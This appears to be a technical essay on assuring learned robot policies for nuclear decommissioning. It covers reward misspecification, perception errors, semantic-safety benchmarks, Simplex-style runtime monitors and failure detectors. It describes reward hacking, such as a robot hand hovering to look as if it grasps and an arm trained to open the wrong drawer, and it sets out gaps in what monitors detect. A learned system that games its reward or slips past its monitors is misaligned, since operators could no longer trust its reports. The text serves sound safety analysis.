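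The robot hand learned to hover in front of the camera, which looked like grasping. It did this without any intent to deceive, because training strengthened whatever earned approval and hovering was easier to learn than grasping. An operator who checks a glovebox robot through a single camera could also approve a grasp that never happened.

A reward can also go wrong when engineers write it out in full. Suppose they train an arm to place uranium fuel pellets (small ceramic cylinders) in a tray. They give 10 points for a pellet in the tray, subtract 0.5 points per second to discourage delay, and subtract 5 points if the gripper touches the tray. After 7 seconds, the arm is 30 centimetres above the tray. It can spend another 5 seconds lowering the pellet, with a 10 per cent chance of touching the tray, or drop it immediately, with a 5 per cent chance that it bounces out.

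| Part of the reward | Lower the pellet, then let go | Let go from 30 cm |
|---|---|---|
| Pellet in the tray (+10) | 10.0 | 9.5 |
| Time (−0.5 per second) | −6.0 | −3.5 |
| Gripper touches the tray (−5) | −0.5 | 0 |
| Expected total | 3.5 | 6.0 |

Training will favour dropping the pellet. The pellet lands at about 2.4 metres per second and may chip, which would leave radioactive dust in the box, but the reward does not depend on either. The penalty for touching the tray, which the engineers added for safety, makes the problem slightly worse because an arm that stays well above the tray never touches it.

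The engineers could subtract 2 points for every metre per second of impact speed. The drop would then score about 1.1, and lowering the pellet would score higher. But somebody has to think of the dust before writing that penalty, and the next omission may be harder to spot. Constrained reinforcement learning sets limits on harm separately from the reward, but someone still has to name the harm. Dharna and colleagues conclude that engineers should distrust a new objective even after extensive experiments. Their examples include simulated agents that exploited a flaw in the simulator to push ramps through solid walls, so even a sound reward can produce behaviour that makes no sense on a real machine.

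### Rewards that come from another network

Writing a reward by hand for every job is slow, so engineers increasingly use a second neural network, called a reward model. It takes the instruction and a video of the robot's attempt, and outputs a score. Engineers then don't have to list everything that matters, but the network can score an attempt wrongly.

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) compared human and automatic scoring for giving a real robot arm extra training in moving a toy monkey onto a towel. Before this training, the arm succeeded in 5 per cent of trials. Success rose to 75 per cent when a person scored the attempts, 50 per cent with the team's own reward model, and only 10 per cent with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model built for reasoning about robot tasks. With 20 trials per condition these figures are rough, but the differences are large. The inaccurate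 rewards mostly slowed learning, and the paper does not report that the arm found a way to exploit them.

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) reports a clearer case of exploitation. The team used a published reward model, Robometer, to train a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the rate at which the arm opened the upper drawer instead rose by 10.9 points. When the team repeated the training with the simulator's own record of whether the task was complete, success rose and wrong-drawer failures hardly changed.

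The team then ran the policies on a physical arm, with 120 trials for each type of training. Before the extra training, the arm opened the wrong drawer in 8.3 per cent of trials. After training with Robometer, it opened the wrong drawer in 24.2 per cent and the right one in 17.5 per cent. The arm learned this behaviour in simulation, so the experiment shows that such an exploit can carry over to a real arm, but it does not show a robot discovering one on real hardware.

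Robometer did not prefer the wrong drawer. On a scale from 0 to 1, it gave successes an average of 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures 0.61, while the average over all attempts was 0.32. Most failures achieve almost nothing and score low, whereas opening the wrong drawer looks like progress. Luo and colleagues show that, when training changes the policy only slightly, the frequency *p*(*c*) of an outcome *c* changes according to

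d log *p*(*c*) / d(1/β) = E[*r* | *c*] − E[*r*]

where 1/β measures how strongly training favours reward, E[*r* | *c*] is the average reward for that outcome, and E[*r*] is the average over all attempts. The right-hand side is 0.32 for successes and 0.29 for wrong-drawer failures, so training makes both more common at almost the same rate, at the expense of the low-scoring attempts.

The usual checks would miss this. An engineer would see success rising during training and would find that Robometer scores a random success above a random failure 85 per cent of the time, since most failures are easy to recognise. Against wrong-drawer failures alone, that figure is 54 per cent, barely better than chance. Lee and colleagues found that more accurate reward models lead to more successful policies, and *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports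 that a learned reward raised success on four real tasks from about 30 to about 90 per cent within 200 attempts. Neither finding conflicts with CriticHack, because one cannot tell from a success rate which kinds of failure remain.

Engineers can apply the formula before training because it needs only the untrained policy's attempts. They label those attempts, score them with the reward model, and reject the reward model if wrong-object failures score higher than the attempts they would replace. This check predicted the outcome in all nine of the team's studies, although the team made two of the predictions after training. The studies cover only two simulated tasks, and the best policy succeeded in a fifth of the physical trials.

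To correct this, Luo and colleagues return every object that the instruction does not name to its original position after each simulated attempt, then render the images again and score the new ones. An arm that opened the wrong drawer then gets no credit for it, and on the physical robot the wrong-drawer rate fell to 10.8 per cent. In a glovebox, however, this could hide harm. If the instruction names only the pipe and the container, the procedure would also return a displaced glove to its place before scoring, and the reward would not reflect that the arm had caught it.

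### A scene misread

Even with a sound goal, the robot has to find the right object, and nuclear waste is hard to recognise in images. A contaminated rubber glove can take almost any shape, and objects in a heap hide parts of one another. Engineers also lack labelled pictures, because nobody has labelled a collection for legacy waste similar to ImageNet, a standard collection of 14 million images. *Self-supervised cross-modality learning for uncertainty-aware object detection and recognition* (Mehboob, Sun and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that labelling ImageNet took about 22 years of human effort.

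Researchers ran YOLOv3, a widely used object detector, on a picture of mock nuclear waste. It labelled most of the objects "bottle", including a plastic pipe, to which it gave a confidence score of 0.63. To address this, they labelled a few images by hand, trained a simpler classifier on them, and used it to label a much larger set for training the detector. The classifier also passes on an estimate of its own uncertainty, so that the detector gives lower scores when it is likely to be wrong. The resulting detector significantly outperformed the same network trained directly on the hand-labelled images.

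The confidence score matters because it may decide when a person takes over. The AI company Faculty and the waste firm Veolia built a demonstration in which a robot called Dexter identifies the type and material of each object and chooses a drum for it. If the robot cannot decide, a person finishes the job remotely, according to Faculty's *Making nuclear decommissioning safer with AI*. This is sensible for objects that the network finds ambiguous, but it would not catch a pipe labelled "bottle" with a score of 0.63 if the threshold for calling a person were 0.5. The trial used simulated radioactivity and Faculty gives no error rate, so an operator can't use the trial to predict how many items would go into the wrong drum.

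Some of these mistakes would have no visible effect when they happen. Mehboob and colleagues point out that Sellafield will also need an inventory of what each new container holds, and that the quantities are too large for people to compile it by hand. A wrong label would then enter that inventory even if the arm picked up and placed the object correctly.

A glovebox window can reflect the robot's arm. The reflection appears as far behind the glass as the arm is in front of it, so an image network may detect a second gripper outside the box. Depth cameras, many of which measure distance with infrared light, can fail on glass because some of the light passes through and some bounces away. *Robotic Perception of Transparent Objects* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2023) reviews this problem for robots in general and discusses adding thermal cameras or polarised imaging. Polarisation can help separate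 light reflected from the glass from light that has passed through it. It is an open question how often window reflections would mislead a glovebox robot, but the York team's mock glovebox has a glass wall, which suggests that they expected trouble.

Vision-language-action models are also sensitive to more ordinary changes. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varied one aspect at a time of LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tabletop tasks. OpenVLA-OFT, an openly available model, completed 97.1 per cent of the original tasks. It completed 92.4 per cent with a new background, 85.8 per cent under new lighting and 76.7 per cent with blurred or otherwise degraded images. Moving the camera reduced its success rate to 59.7 per cent, and that of another model, π0, from 94.2 to 15.8 per cent. Some of the camera changes were large, up to twice the original distance or tens of degrees around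 the scene, but a person steering by the same picture would notice the new angle and adjust.

A second camera on the robot's wrist helps considerably. When Fei and colleagues replaced the external view with a black image, three models that also had a wrist camera still completed between 43 and 67 per cent of tasks. Mulvana and colleagues' design has both, with wide-angle cameras on the glovebox and another camera at the end of the arm.

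### Cameras under radiation

*Video Cameras used in Beam Instrumentation* (2020) distinguishes three ways radiation degrades cameras: gradual damage from the total dose, displacement of atoms in the sensor (mainly by neutrons), and random upsets from single particles. The effect often looks like snow in the picture. Engineers measure the absorbed dose in grays (Gy), where one gray is one joule per kilogram of material.

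The rate at which a camera receives radiation can affect its images more than the total dose does. Aslam, Saha and colleagues exposed ordinary cameras to 100 Gy of gamma radiation at two rates, 0.55 Gy per minute (about three hours) and 1.34 Gy per minute (about an hour and a quarter), in *Gamma-induced Degradation Analysis of Commercial off-the-shelf Camera Sensors*. Image quality depended strongly on the rate but changed little as the dose built up. Cameras with built-in processing electronics degraded more than bare sensors.

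*Gamma Induced Image Degradation Analysis of Robot Vision Sensor* reports that images taken at dose rates up to 3 Gy per minute remained usable for surveillance but became unreliable for visual odometry, in which software works out the robot's movement by comparing successive images. An operator watching the monitor could therefore think the camera is working when the robot can no longer rely on it. *D5.1*, from the British nuclear robotics research programme NCNR, stresses that operators need to know when a sensor is failing. The team built models to predict how long a sensor will last.

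The beam-instrumentation overview describes two kinds of camera that tolerate more radiation: a type of solid-state camera whose image first degraded noticeably at 140,000 Gy, and older tube cameras that ran for many years at the physics laboratory CERN. A policy trained on pictures from an ordinary camera would presumably need new training data for either. The wrist camera goes closer to the waste than any other, and halving the distance to a small source quadruples the dose rate, so the camera that helps the policy most is likely to have the noisiest picture. These problems should matter more in hot cells and damaged reactors than in most gloveboxes, where people can work at the window.

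### An instruction ignored

In the LIBERO-Plus tests, rewording the instruction lowered the success rate less than most other changes did. OpenVLA-OFT still completed 81.5 per cent of tasks when Fei and colleagues replaced short commands with longer or more roundabout ones. But when they gave it no instruction at all, its success hardly changed on one group of tasks, which differ mainly in the object to pick up. Its tolerance of rewording may therefore not show that it understands language well.

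They then changed what the instruction asked for. In one scene, the original command was to pick up the alphabet soup, and the new one named the tomato sauce, which was also on the table. The success rate fell almost to zero. The models tended to carry on with the original task, apparently because the scene resembled one where they had learned to pick up the soup. Similarly, a glovebox robot that had always moved the longer piece of pipe in training might still do so when told to "pick up the short piece".

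High scores on reworded instructions in newer tests are therefore weak evidence that a model follows instructions. *DIVA* (2026) describes the 1,537 reworded instructions in the finished benchmark as keeping the intended task the same, so a model that ignores language can still pass. A better test is to ask for a different target in the same scene, as Fei and colleagues did with the soup.

One response is to separate language from movement. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a system in which a planner breaks the instruction into simple steps and a second network carries them out. The network that moves the arm therefore never receives the operator's wording. The planner can still produce the wrong steps, but an operator could read them before the robot moves. This separation did not make the system robust to camera movement,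 which reduced its success rate to 9.8 per cent.

Reward models are also sensitive to how an instruction is worded. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) examines how they can give the same movement contradictory scores when someone paraphrases the instruction. Training with such a model could reward an action under one phrasing and discourage it under another.

### Instructions that a robot should refuse

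A robot can hurt someone by following its instruction exactly. Researchers call the ability to recognise such cases "semantic safety", because it depends on what the objects and actions mean. A collision detector can sense that the arm has hit something, but it cannot detect that two chemicals should be kept out of the same drum.

The main tests come from a series of benchmarks named ASIMOV. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced the first, along with "robot constitutions", rules written in ordinary language that a model consults when judging an action. *Gemini Robotics* (2025), Google DeepMind's report on its robot models, explains the scoring. A model answers questions about whether a situation or action is safe, and its score is the share of answers that match human judgement. Some of the scenarios come from records of real injuries. Google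 DeepMind's robot-specific model performed about as well as its general one.

ASIMOV-2.0 followed in September 2025. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) describes its three parts: written injury scenarios, generated videos of injuries, and images paired with a physical limit the robot must respect, such as not lifting more than 20 kilograms. The last part is closest to nuclear work, where a procedure might set a maximum weight or forbid a particular tool.

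These benchmarks mostly measure judgement rather than behaviour. A model that correctly answers "no, this is dangerous" when asked about an action may still carry it out when told to, particularly if a different network moves the arm. The problem is worse if the model ignores its instructions, as in the soup experiment, because it then can't refuse the dangerous ones.

Injury records also contain few of the dangers specific to nuclear sites. "Put the second can next to the first" sounds harmless, but if both cans hold plutonium, bringing enough of it together can start a chain reaction. A model could do well on household injuries and still accept this instruction. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes several layers of protection rather than refusal alone, including reasoning about safety before acting and separate systems for avoiding collisions. People can also deliberately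 mislead such models with a doctored instruction or an object placed in view of the camera.

### A movement carried out badly

The robot may have the right goal, object and instruction and still perform the movement badly. In Lee and colleagues' experiment with the toy monkey, a person scored every attempt, so the reward was about as accurate as it could be, but the trained arm still failed in a quarter of its trials.

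Some policies seem to have memorised a path. Fei and colleagues found that several models coped well when extra objects appeared on the table but did much worse when the target moved, apparently because they had learned the target's usual position more than its appearance. Changing the arm's starting position was even more damaging, reducing OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 97.1 to 37.2 per cent and π0's from 94.2 to 6.6 per cent.

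Part of this comes from how engineers represent movement. Many policies output directions in coordinates fixed to the room, so the network has to learn quite different numbers for reaching for a pipe from the left and from the right, although the intention is the same. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) instead expresses each movement in a local frame that depends on what the robot currently observes. Its largest gains came when the camera or the starting position changed.

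In a glovebox, an unusual starting position is likely just after something else has gone wrong. If the gripper slips off the pipe or an operator stops the arm halfway, the policy has to resume from a position its demonstrations may never have covered. As an example of what could follow, Mulvana and colleagues describe an arm that is carrying an object and keeps moving even though its own support frame is in the way.

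LIBERO-Plus does not distinguish between harmless and harmful failures. Stopping short of the pipe and driving the pipe through a glove each count as one failed task. A model with a higher success rate could therefore be more dangerous if its remaining failures are more violent.

### What more data can fix

Many robotics researchers expect larger and more varied training data to remove most of these failures, because a model trained on pipes seen from many angles and in many kinds of light should be able to handle a new angle. Fei and colleagues tested this by generating more than 20,000 successful demonstrations with varied cameras, lighting, layouts and other conditions, then training a version of OpenVLA-OFT on them. Its overall success rate on the benchmark rose from 67.9 to 79.5 per cent.

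The table gives its success rates before and after that training, next to those of two models from 2026 that use different designs.

| Change from the original task | OpenVLA-OFT, before | OpenVLA-OFT, after | *ΔWAM* (2026) | *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 55.6% | 92.8% | 60.9% | 69.7% |
| Arm's starting position | 21.7% | 30.3% | 96.2% | 66.0% |
| Wording | 81.0% | 85.8% | 91.2% | 80.1% |
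| Lighting | 92.7% | 94.9% | 86.8% | 98.3% |
| Background | 91.0% | 93.9% | 94.1% | 93.3% |
| Object layout | 68.7% | 77.6% | 58.4% | 82.1% |

Training on varied data almost solved the camera problem, which is strong evidence for the optimists. But it barely helped with the starting position. ΔWAM does far better there after training on the standard demonstrations, so a model's design can matter more than the amount of data. ΔWAM has the highest overall score of these models, at 87.8 per cent, but it still fails about one task in eight and is the weakest of the four on layout.

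The camera result is also limited because Fei and colleagues generated the training data with the same tools as the test, so the model practised the kinds of change it was later tested on. This approach works for any variation that engineers have thought of and can simulate. The result is weaker evidence of how the model would handle changes nobody expected, such as a cracked window or a swollen container. Real scenes also change in several ways at once, and the team found that pairs of changes harmed performance more than their separate effects would suggest.

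More demonstrations will not correct a faulty reward either. In the CriticHack experiment, extra training made the arm open the wrong drawer more often, and in the pellet example, further practice would only make the arm better at dropping pellets. Better reward models might help, and Luo and colleagues recommend training them on examples in which the robot performs the right action on the wrong object.

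A fixed glovebox avoids some of these problems without any new data. Mulvana and colleagues note that its lighting, pressure and humidity are much easier to control than those of an open workplace. Engineers can also bolt down the cameras and return the arm to the same position before each job, which removes the two changes that reduced performance most in the original LIBERO-Plus tests. They cannot fix the layout, because decommissioning consists largely of picking through objects that nobody has arranged. When the layout changes, the best model in the table still fails almost one task in five, even in a simulated scene without hazards.

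## Monitors that watch a learned robot

A learned policy will still sometimes fail, even with better rewards and more data, so engineers can limit what the robot can do when that happens. A monitor is a separate component that watches the robot or its surroundings and intervenes when the robot approaches a limit. If the monitor is a short conventional program, engineers can assure it in the usual way.

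### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), it was originally meant to let engineers test new and complex controllers safely on critical systems and update control software while a system was running. Learned controllers pose a similar problem because they may perform well but nobody can certify them.

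A Simplex system has an advanced controller, a baseline controller and a decision module that switches between them. The advanced controller does the job well but comes with no guarantee. The baseline controller is less capable, but engineers have shown that it keeps the system safe. The decision module lets the advanced controller run as long as the baseline controller could still take over safely. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) explains that engineers certify the decision module and the baseline controller in advance, so the system stays under proper control even if the advanced controller has bugs. The architecture leaves a learned advanced controller unverified and, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes it, only limits that controller's authority to times when the conditions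 for safety hold.

The baseline controller can be very simple. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which stops aircraft from flying into the ground. Its baseline controller performs a fixed manoeuvre, rolling the aircraft and pulling up. That manoeuvre could not complete a mission, but it only has to get the aircraft away from the ground.

Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that, in the traditional design, the baseline controller keeps control permanently after a switch. This would make a waste-sorting robot impractical, because a single intervention would end its work for the day. Newer versions therefore return control to the learned controller once the robot is safe and stable again. Examples include the design in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) and *SOTER on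 ROS* (2020), a framework for robots that run the widely used Robot Operating System. Phan and colleagues also retrain the neural controller after it causes a switch, but on a nuclear site each retraining would mean repeating the tests.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) relaxes the requirement to certify the baseline controller by replacing the advance proof with checks while the system runs. In one case study, neural networks controlling groups of F-16 aircraft sometimes output unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevented collisions.

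Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, applied the Simplex architecture to mobile robots that follow a path. The advanced controller was a policy learned from demonstrations, and the architecture kept the robots safe even when the team injected faults. The main drawback they describe is that the advanced controller may only operate in states from which engineers have proved that the baseline controller can recover, and a cautious proof makes that region small. They enlarge it by choosing among several baseline controllers and recalculating the region as the situation changes.

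In *Nuclear Inspection Case Study*, Taylor and Benjumea propose a design in which a small mobile robot enters a room of radioactive material to photograph specified places. An ordinary control system would drive the robot. If the robot were about to break a safety requirement, a physically separate, rule-based safety function would bring it to a safe state and keep it there.

### One control cycle

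In this example, a learned policy carries a cut pipe across a glovebox, and the engineers have set a boundary in front of one of the gloves. The monitor repeats four steps every 20 milliseconds.

It begins by reading the arm's joint sensors, from which it calculates the gap *d* between the end of the pipe and the boundary. It also reads the policy's next command before the motors receive it. It then compares *d* with the smallest gap at which it could let this command through and still stop the arm in time:

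d_min = v(T + t_r) + v²/(2a) + m

Here *v* is the speed the command would produce, *T* is the time until the next check, t_r is the delay before the brakes act, *a* is the braking deceleration and *m* is an allowance for measurement error. At 0.25 metres per second, with a 50-millisecond delay, a deceleration of 1 metre per second squared and an allowance of 10 millimetres, d_min is about 59 millimetres. The monitor therefore passes the command on if the gap is 80 millimetres but blocks it if the gap is 55 millimetres. When the command is blocked, the baseline controller takes over, brakes the arm and, if necessary, moves it to a safe state.

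Halving the speed reduces d_min to about 27 millimetres, so a slower arm can work much closer to the glove. The calculation works however unpredictable the policy is, because the only input it takes from the policy is the latest command. But the monitor also needs trustworthy positions for the pipe and the glove, and a neural network can't provide them.

The monitor also needs a gap between the conditions for taking control and giving it back. If it returned control as soon as the arm was a millimetre beyond d_min, the policy would probably issue the same command again, and the arm would jerk back and forth at the boundary.

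### What a monitor can watch

In its work for ONR, Adelard distinguishes monitors by what they read. Environment monitors read the inputs and surroundings, health monitors read the internal state of the learned component, and behaviour monitors read its outputs.

An environment monitor checks that the robot is still in its operating domain, the conditions engineers have specified for its use. A light meter in the glovebox could pause the arm when a lamp fails, and a weighing plate could reject an item that is too heavy. These checks are simple and trustworthy because their limits are numbers. Other checks are much harder to write. For example, deciding whether a particular image shows the object clearly may need another neural network.

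Researchers have tried to solve this with out-of-distribution detection, which looks for inputs unlike those in the training data. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (2021) notes that a network can give wrong outputs with high confidence on such inputs, and suggests that a robot respond by entering a fail-safe mode or handing control to an operator. In the glovebox, a detector might flag a swollen container because the training data included none.

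Adelard advises against relying heavily on detectors of unfamiliar inputs. The training data determines what a detector treats as normal, so the detector has many of the same assurance problems as the policy. All such methods assume that the training data has the same distribution as the data in use, which is hard to establish for an old glovebox whose contents nobody has catalogued. Some also make the network's predictions less accurate. Adelard recommends making the learned component more robust and using the hazard analysis to work out what happens when the detector misses an unfamiliar input. Operators can sometimes change the surroundings too, for example by adding lamps so that the light never falls below the level in the training images.

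Detecting unfamiliar inputs is also an imperfect way to detect danger, because a policy may handle a pipe of a new colour well and misjudge one that looks just like those in training. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that very good detection scores can give a false impression of safety, and that engineers should judge a monitor by how many wrong predictions it rejects. Lin and Dutta (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, describe a monitor that predicts safety violations. It forecasts the path of a small racing car and raises an alarm if that path ends in a collision. An equivalent monitor for a glovebox would forecast the path of the pipe and check it against the gloves, whether or not the pipe looked familiar.

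A health monitor usually relies on a measure of the network's confidence. Engineers can train the network to output this measure, derive it from the strength of the output signal, or alter the input slightly and check whether the answer changes. Adelard warns against treating such a value as a probability or using it in a reliability calculation. The detector that labelled a plastic pipe "bottle" with a confidence of 0.63 was not right 63 per cent of the time on pipes. A health monitor can detect hesitation, such as a policy alternating between two grasps, but it will miss errors that the network makes with high confidence.

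A behaviour monitor checks what the policy is about to do or has just done. Examples include the glove boundary and limits on speed, force and range of movement. These monitors are the easiest to assure because their checks don't depend on how the policy selected a movement. However, Adelard points out that nobody can list every wrong output of a complex component, so engineers have to restrict the robot to outputs they know are safe. Tighter restrictions reduce the benefit of using AI. A long sequence of actions is also difficult to judge one command at a time. If engineers can't determine whether a whole plan is right, the monitor can only react once the robot enters an unsafe state. A simulator may help by running the plan on a virtual copy of the glovebox first, if the copy is accurate.

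### Where the robot may operate

Adelard describes the limits that monitors need as overlapping regions of operating conditions. The safe region covers conditions where the system causes no harm, which engineers identify from the hazard analysis. The effective region covers conditions where the learned component does its job, as shown by the supplier's tests. The operational envelope covers the conditions the operator expects in normal use, and it should lie inside both other regions.

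Suppose the hazard analysis finds that a piece of pipe longer than 60 centimetres could reach a glove from anywhere on the work table. The supplier has tested the arm on pieces up to 40 centimetres, and the operator plans to give it pieces of 10 to 30 centimetres. The arm may fumble a 50-centimetre piece, but the piece can't reach a glove, and the arm can try again or signal for help. A 70-centimetre piece is outside the safe region, so a monitor has to intervene before the arm lifts it. A light beam at the right distance would detect a piece of that length without any learned component.

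The boundary of the effective region is the least reliable of these, because a learned component can fail on an unusual case well inside it, such as a 20-centimetre piece with a bright reflection along one side. Safety therefore has to depend on the safe region, which engineers can define without knowing how well the policy works.

### How a failure detector sets its threshold

An arm can miss the pipe and carry an empty gripper to the container without exceeding its movement limits. Researchers have therefore built failure detectors, which monitor a learned policy and estimate whether it is about to fail its task. At each moment *t*, the detector calculates a score s_t and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold δ_t.

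Many recent detectors set the threshold by conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past runs to limit how often an alarm is false. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, collect successful runs and divide them into two groups. From one group they calculate the average score μ_t at each moment of the task. For each run *j* in the other group, they find its largest departure from that average, D_j, after dividing by a scale w_t that can allow for moments at which successful runs vary more. They then choose a number *h* that a share 1 − α of the D_j values do not exceed, where α is the acceptable rate of false alarms. The threshold is

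δ_t = μ_t + h·w_t

With 19 runs in the second group and α = 0.05, *h* is the largest of the 19 departures. If one new successful run is added from the same conditions, each of the 20 runs is equally likely to have the largest departure, so the new run has a 1 in 20 chance of crossing the threshold. The method therefore works for any kind of score, including one from a neural network whose workings nobody understands.

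A successful run is guaranteed to stay below the threshold from start to finish with probability at least 1 − α. This probability is an average over all the sets of 19 runs that engineers might have collected. About one set in seven would give a real false-alarm rate above 10 per cent. With fewer than 19 runs, even the highest threshold obtainable from the data can't guarantee a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent or less. Xu and colleagues used between 12 and 23 runs for this step on their real robot, so some of their thresholds could guarantee only a rate of about 5.3 to 7.7 per cent.

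The guarantee on false alarms does not cover missed failures, so even a detector that never raised an alarm would meet it. The guarantee is calculated without data from failed runs. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) states this limit for its own detector, FIPER, and explains that a guarantee about failures would need such data.

Conformal prediction also assumes exchangeability, which means that the past runs and the new run come from conditions so similar that shuffling their order would make no difference. Changes inside a glovebox can easily break this assumption. If engineers collect the past runs with a clean window and dust later settles on it, the new runs no longer come from the same conditions. *SAFE* (2025), which tested a detector for vision-language-action models, set thresholds on familiar tasks and applied them to new ones. False alarms stayed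 near the guaranteed rate on two of five sets of tasks and exceeded it on the other three.

### Results on real arms

*SAFE* describes a health monitor in Adelard's sense. It feeds the policy's internal activations into a small network trained on both successful and failed runs. The team tested it on a real arm with 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer and putting a knife on a plate, and recorded 30 successes and 30 failures for each. On the ten tasks that also supplied training data, the monitor scored a randomly chosen failed run higher than a randomly chosen successful one 87 per cent of the time. On the three tasks left out of training, it did so 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A detector trained on failures with drawers and cups may therefore help little when the robot first handles a swollen container.

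FAIL-Detect, a detector by Xu and colleagues, needs no data from failed runs and treats unfamiliarity as a sign of failure. They tested it on a two-armed robot that folded a towel or wiped up a spill, with 20 to 50 test runs in each setting. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures it caught and the share of successes it did not flag, was about 74 per cent. That figure uses the best of several scoring methods in each setting, so an engineer who had to choose one method in advance should expect somewhat lower accuracy.

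The team also crumpled the towel and put a blue spatula beside it, or replaced the usual white or grey towel with a green one. With thresholds set from normal runs, the detector at times flagged almost every run, including most of the successful ones, which is the weakness Adelard warns about. New thresholds set from successful runs in the changed conditions worked better, but an operator would have to collect those runs before knowing whether the robot was safe in those conditions. Some of the flagged successes were slow and jerky, and the team suggests that perhaps they should count as failures.

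Detectors have improved since then, but not enough to change the overall conclusion. *RAFAIL* (2026) tracks the relationships between the objects that matter to a task, such as the gripper and the item it should hold. It reached a balanced accuracy of 73.4 per cent on three real tasks, compared with 65.2 per cent for the best alternative in the same test.

In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tried to make *SAFE*'s approach more robust by adding runs with extra objects and reworded instructions to the data used for training and for setting the threshold. They measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are genuine, and averaged it over nine threshold settings. On a real arm with new objects, clutter and changed lighting, their method raised F1 from 0.41 to 0.54 for one policy and from 0.75 to 0.81 for another.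 But a detector that raised an alarm on every run would have scored 0.73 for the first policy and 0.77 for the second. That comparison is a little unfair, since F1 favours constant alarms when most runs fail, as they did here, but it still shows that the first policy's detector was far from useful.

These figures are little help in judging whether the warning comes in time. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) counts a failure as detected if the alarm sounds at any point in the failed run, even at the end. In the real-arm examples in *SAFE*, the alarm came after the policy had frozen or the object had slipped out of the gripper. Xu and colleagues' scores similarly jumped when a simulated gripper lost its hold. An object that falls 30 centimetres lands a quarter of a second later, so such an alarm could prevent the next mistake but not the drop. Some simulated results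 are more encouraging. With one policy, the detector in *SAFE* predicted 40 per cent of the failures after the first step. However, the team recorded all these runs without intervening, so they did not test whether the warnings could prevent accidents.

Some failures may leave almost no detectable trace. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) studies simulated runs that the robot wrongly reported as successes. A detector could tell them from real successes using the robot's own motion sensors, but only through velocity differences of about one part in a thousand, too small for a real robot's sensors to resolve.

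A failure detector can also miss harm, because a robot may tear a glove and still complete its task. If engineers include such runs among the successes used to set the detector's threshold, it will treat torn gloves as normal. To prevent this, they would have to check the gloves after each run and label harm separately from task failure.

### Why most alarms would be false

Failure detectors look better in experiments than they would in service, because roughly half of the test runs in these experiments are failures, and a robot that failed so often would never go into service. Suppose a glovebox robot fails 10 of 1,000 tasks, and its detector catches 95 per cent of failures and raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of successes, which is much better than any of the results on real arms. About 50 of the detector's 59 or so alarms would still be false.

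| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task would fail | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Task would succeed | 49.5 | 940.5 | 990 |
| Total | 59 | 941 | 1,000 |

Only 9.5 of the 59 alarms, or about one in six, are genuine, even though the detector is not faulty. Successes are so common that the small share it wrongly flags outnumbers the failures it catches. If the detector caught 74 per cent of failures and raised no alarm for 74 per cent of successes, it would give about 7 genuine alarms and 257 false ones. Operators who see that many false alarms may start to dismiss the genuine ones.

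One remedy is to require two signals to agree. FIPER raises an alarm only if the robot's observations look unfamiliar and its planned actions are also unusually uncertain. If two detectors each had the error rates in the table and made their mistakes independently, requiring both would leave about 9 genuine alarms and 2.5 false ones. Their mistakes are unlikely to be independent, though, because glare on the window could affect both signals. Requiring both also means that a failure goes undetected if either detector misses it.

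### When stopping is the wrong response

An alarm is only useful if the robot can reach a safe state. Adelard expects the monitor to bring the system to a safe state, hand over to another system, or both. For a learned robot, the other system will usually be a person, since a conventional program could rarely finish the job. In a fenced factory cell, stopping the arm is enough to make it safe, but in hazardous handling, cutting the power can leave the robot in a worse position than letting it finish.

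If the monitor cuts the power while the arm holds a 20-kilogram container half a metre above the floor, brakes can lock the joints, but a gripper that needs compressed air or electric current to stay closed may open. The container would then hit the floor at about 3 metres per second. A spring-closed gripper would keep hold of the container, leaving it hanging from the arm until someone restores the power. That may be acceptable for an hour but not for a week. A better fallback is to lower the load onto a reserved place and then stop. The motors have to keep running for a few more seconds to do this, so the monitor has to start the manoeuvre early enough and rely on the program that performs it.

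Waste often enters and leaves a hot cell through a port with a shielded door, and a robot arm that stops halfway through the port keeps the door from closing. As with TEPCO's arm at Fukushima, the safe state is outside the port, so the robot has to move to reach it.

Stopping can also strand the robot where only people can recover it. Suppose one stop in ten leaves the arm jammed against something or out of reach of the remote controls. If the robot stopped at each of the 59 alarms in the example above, people would have to go in about six times per thousand tasks, and in about five of those cases the task would have succeeded without the stop. Because each entry puts someone at risk, a more sensitive detector could increase the total harm even though it catches more failures.

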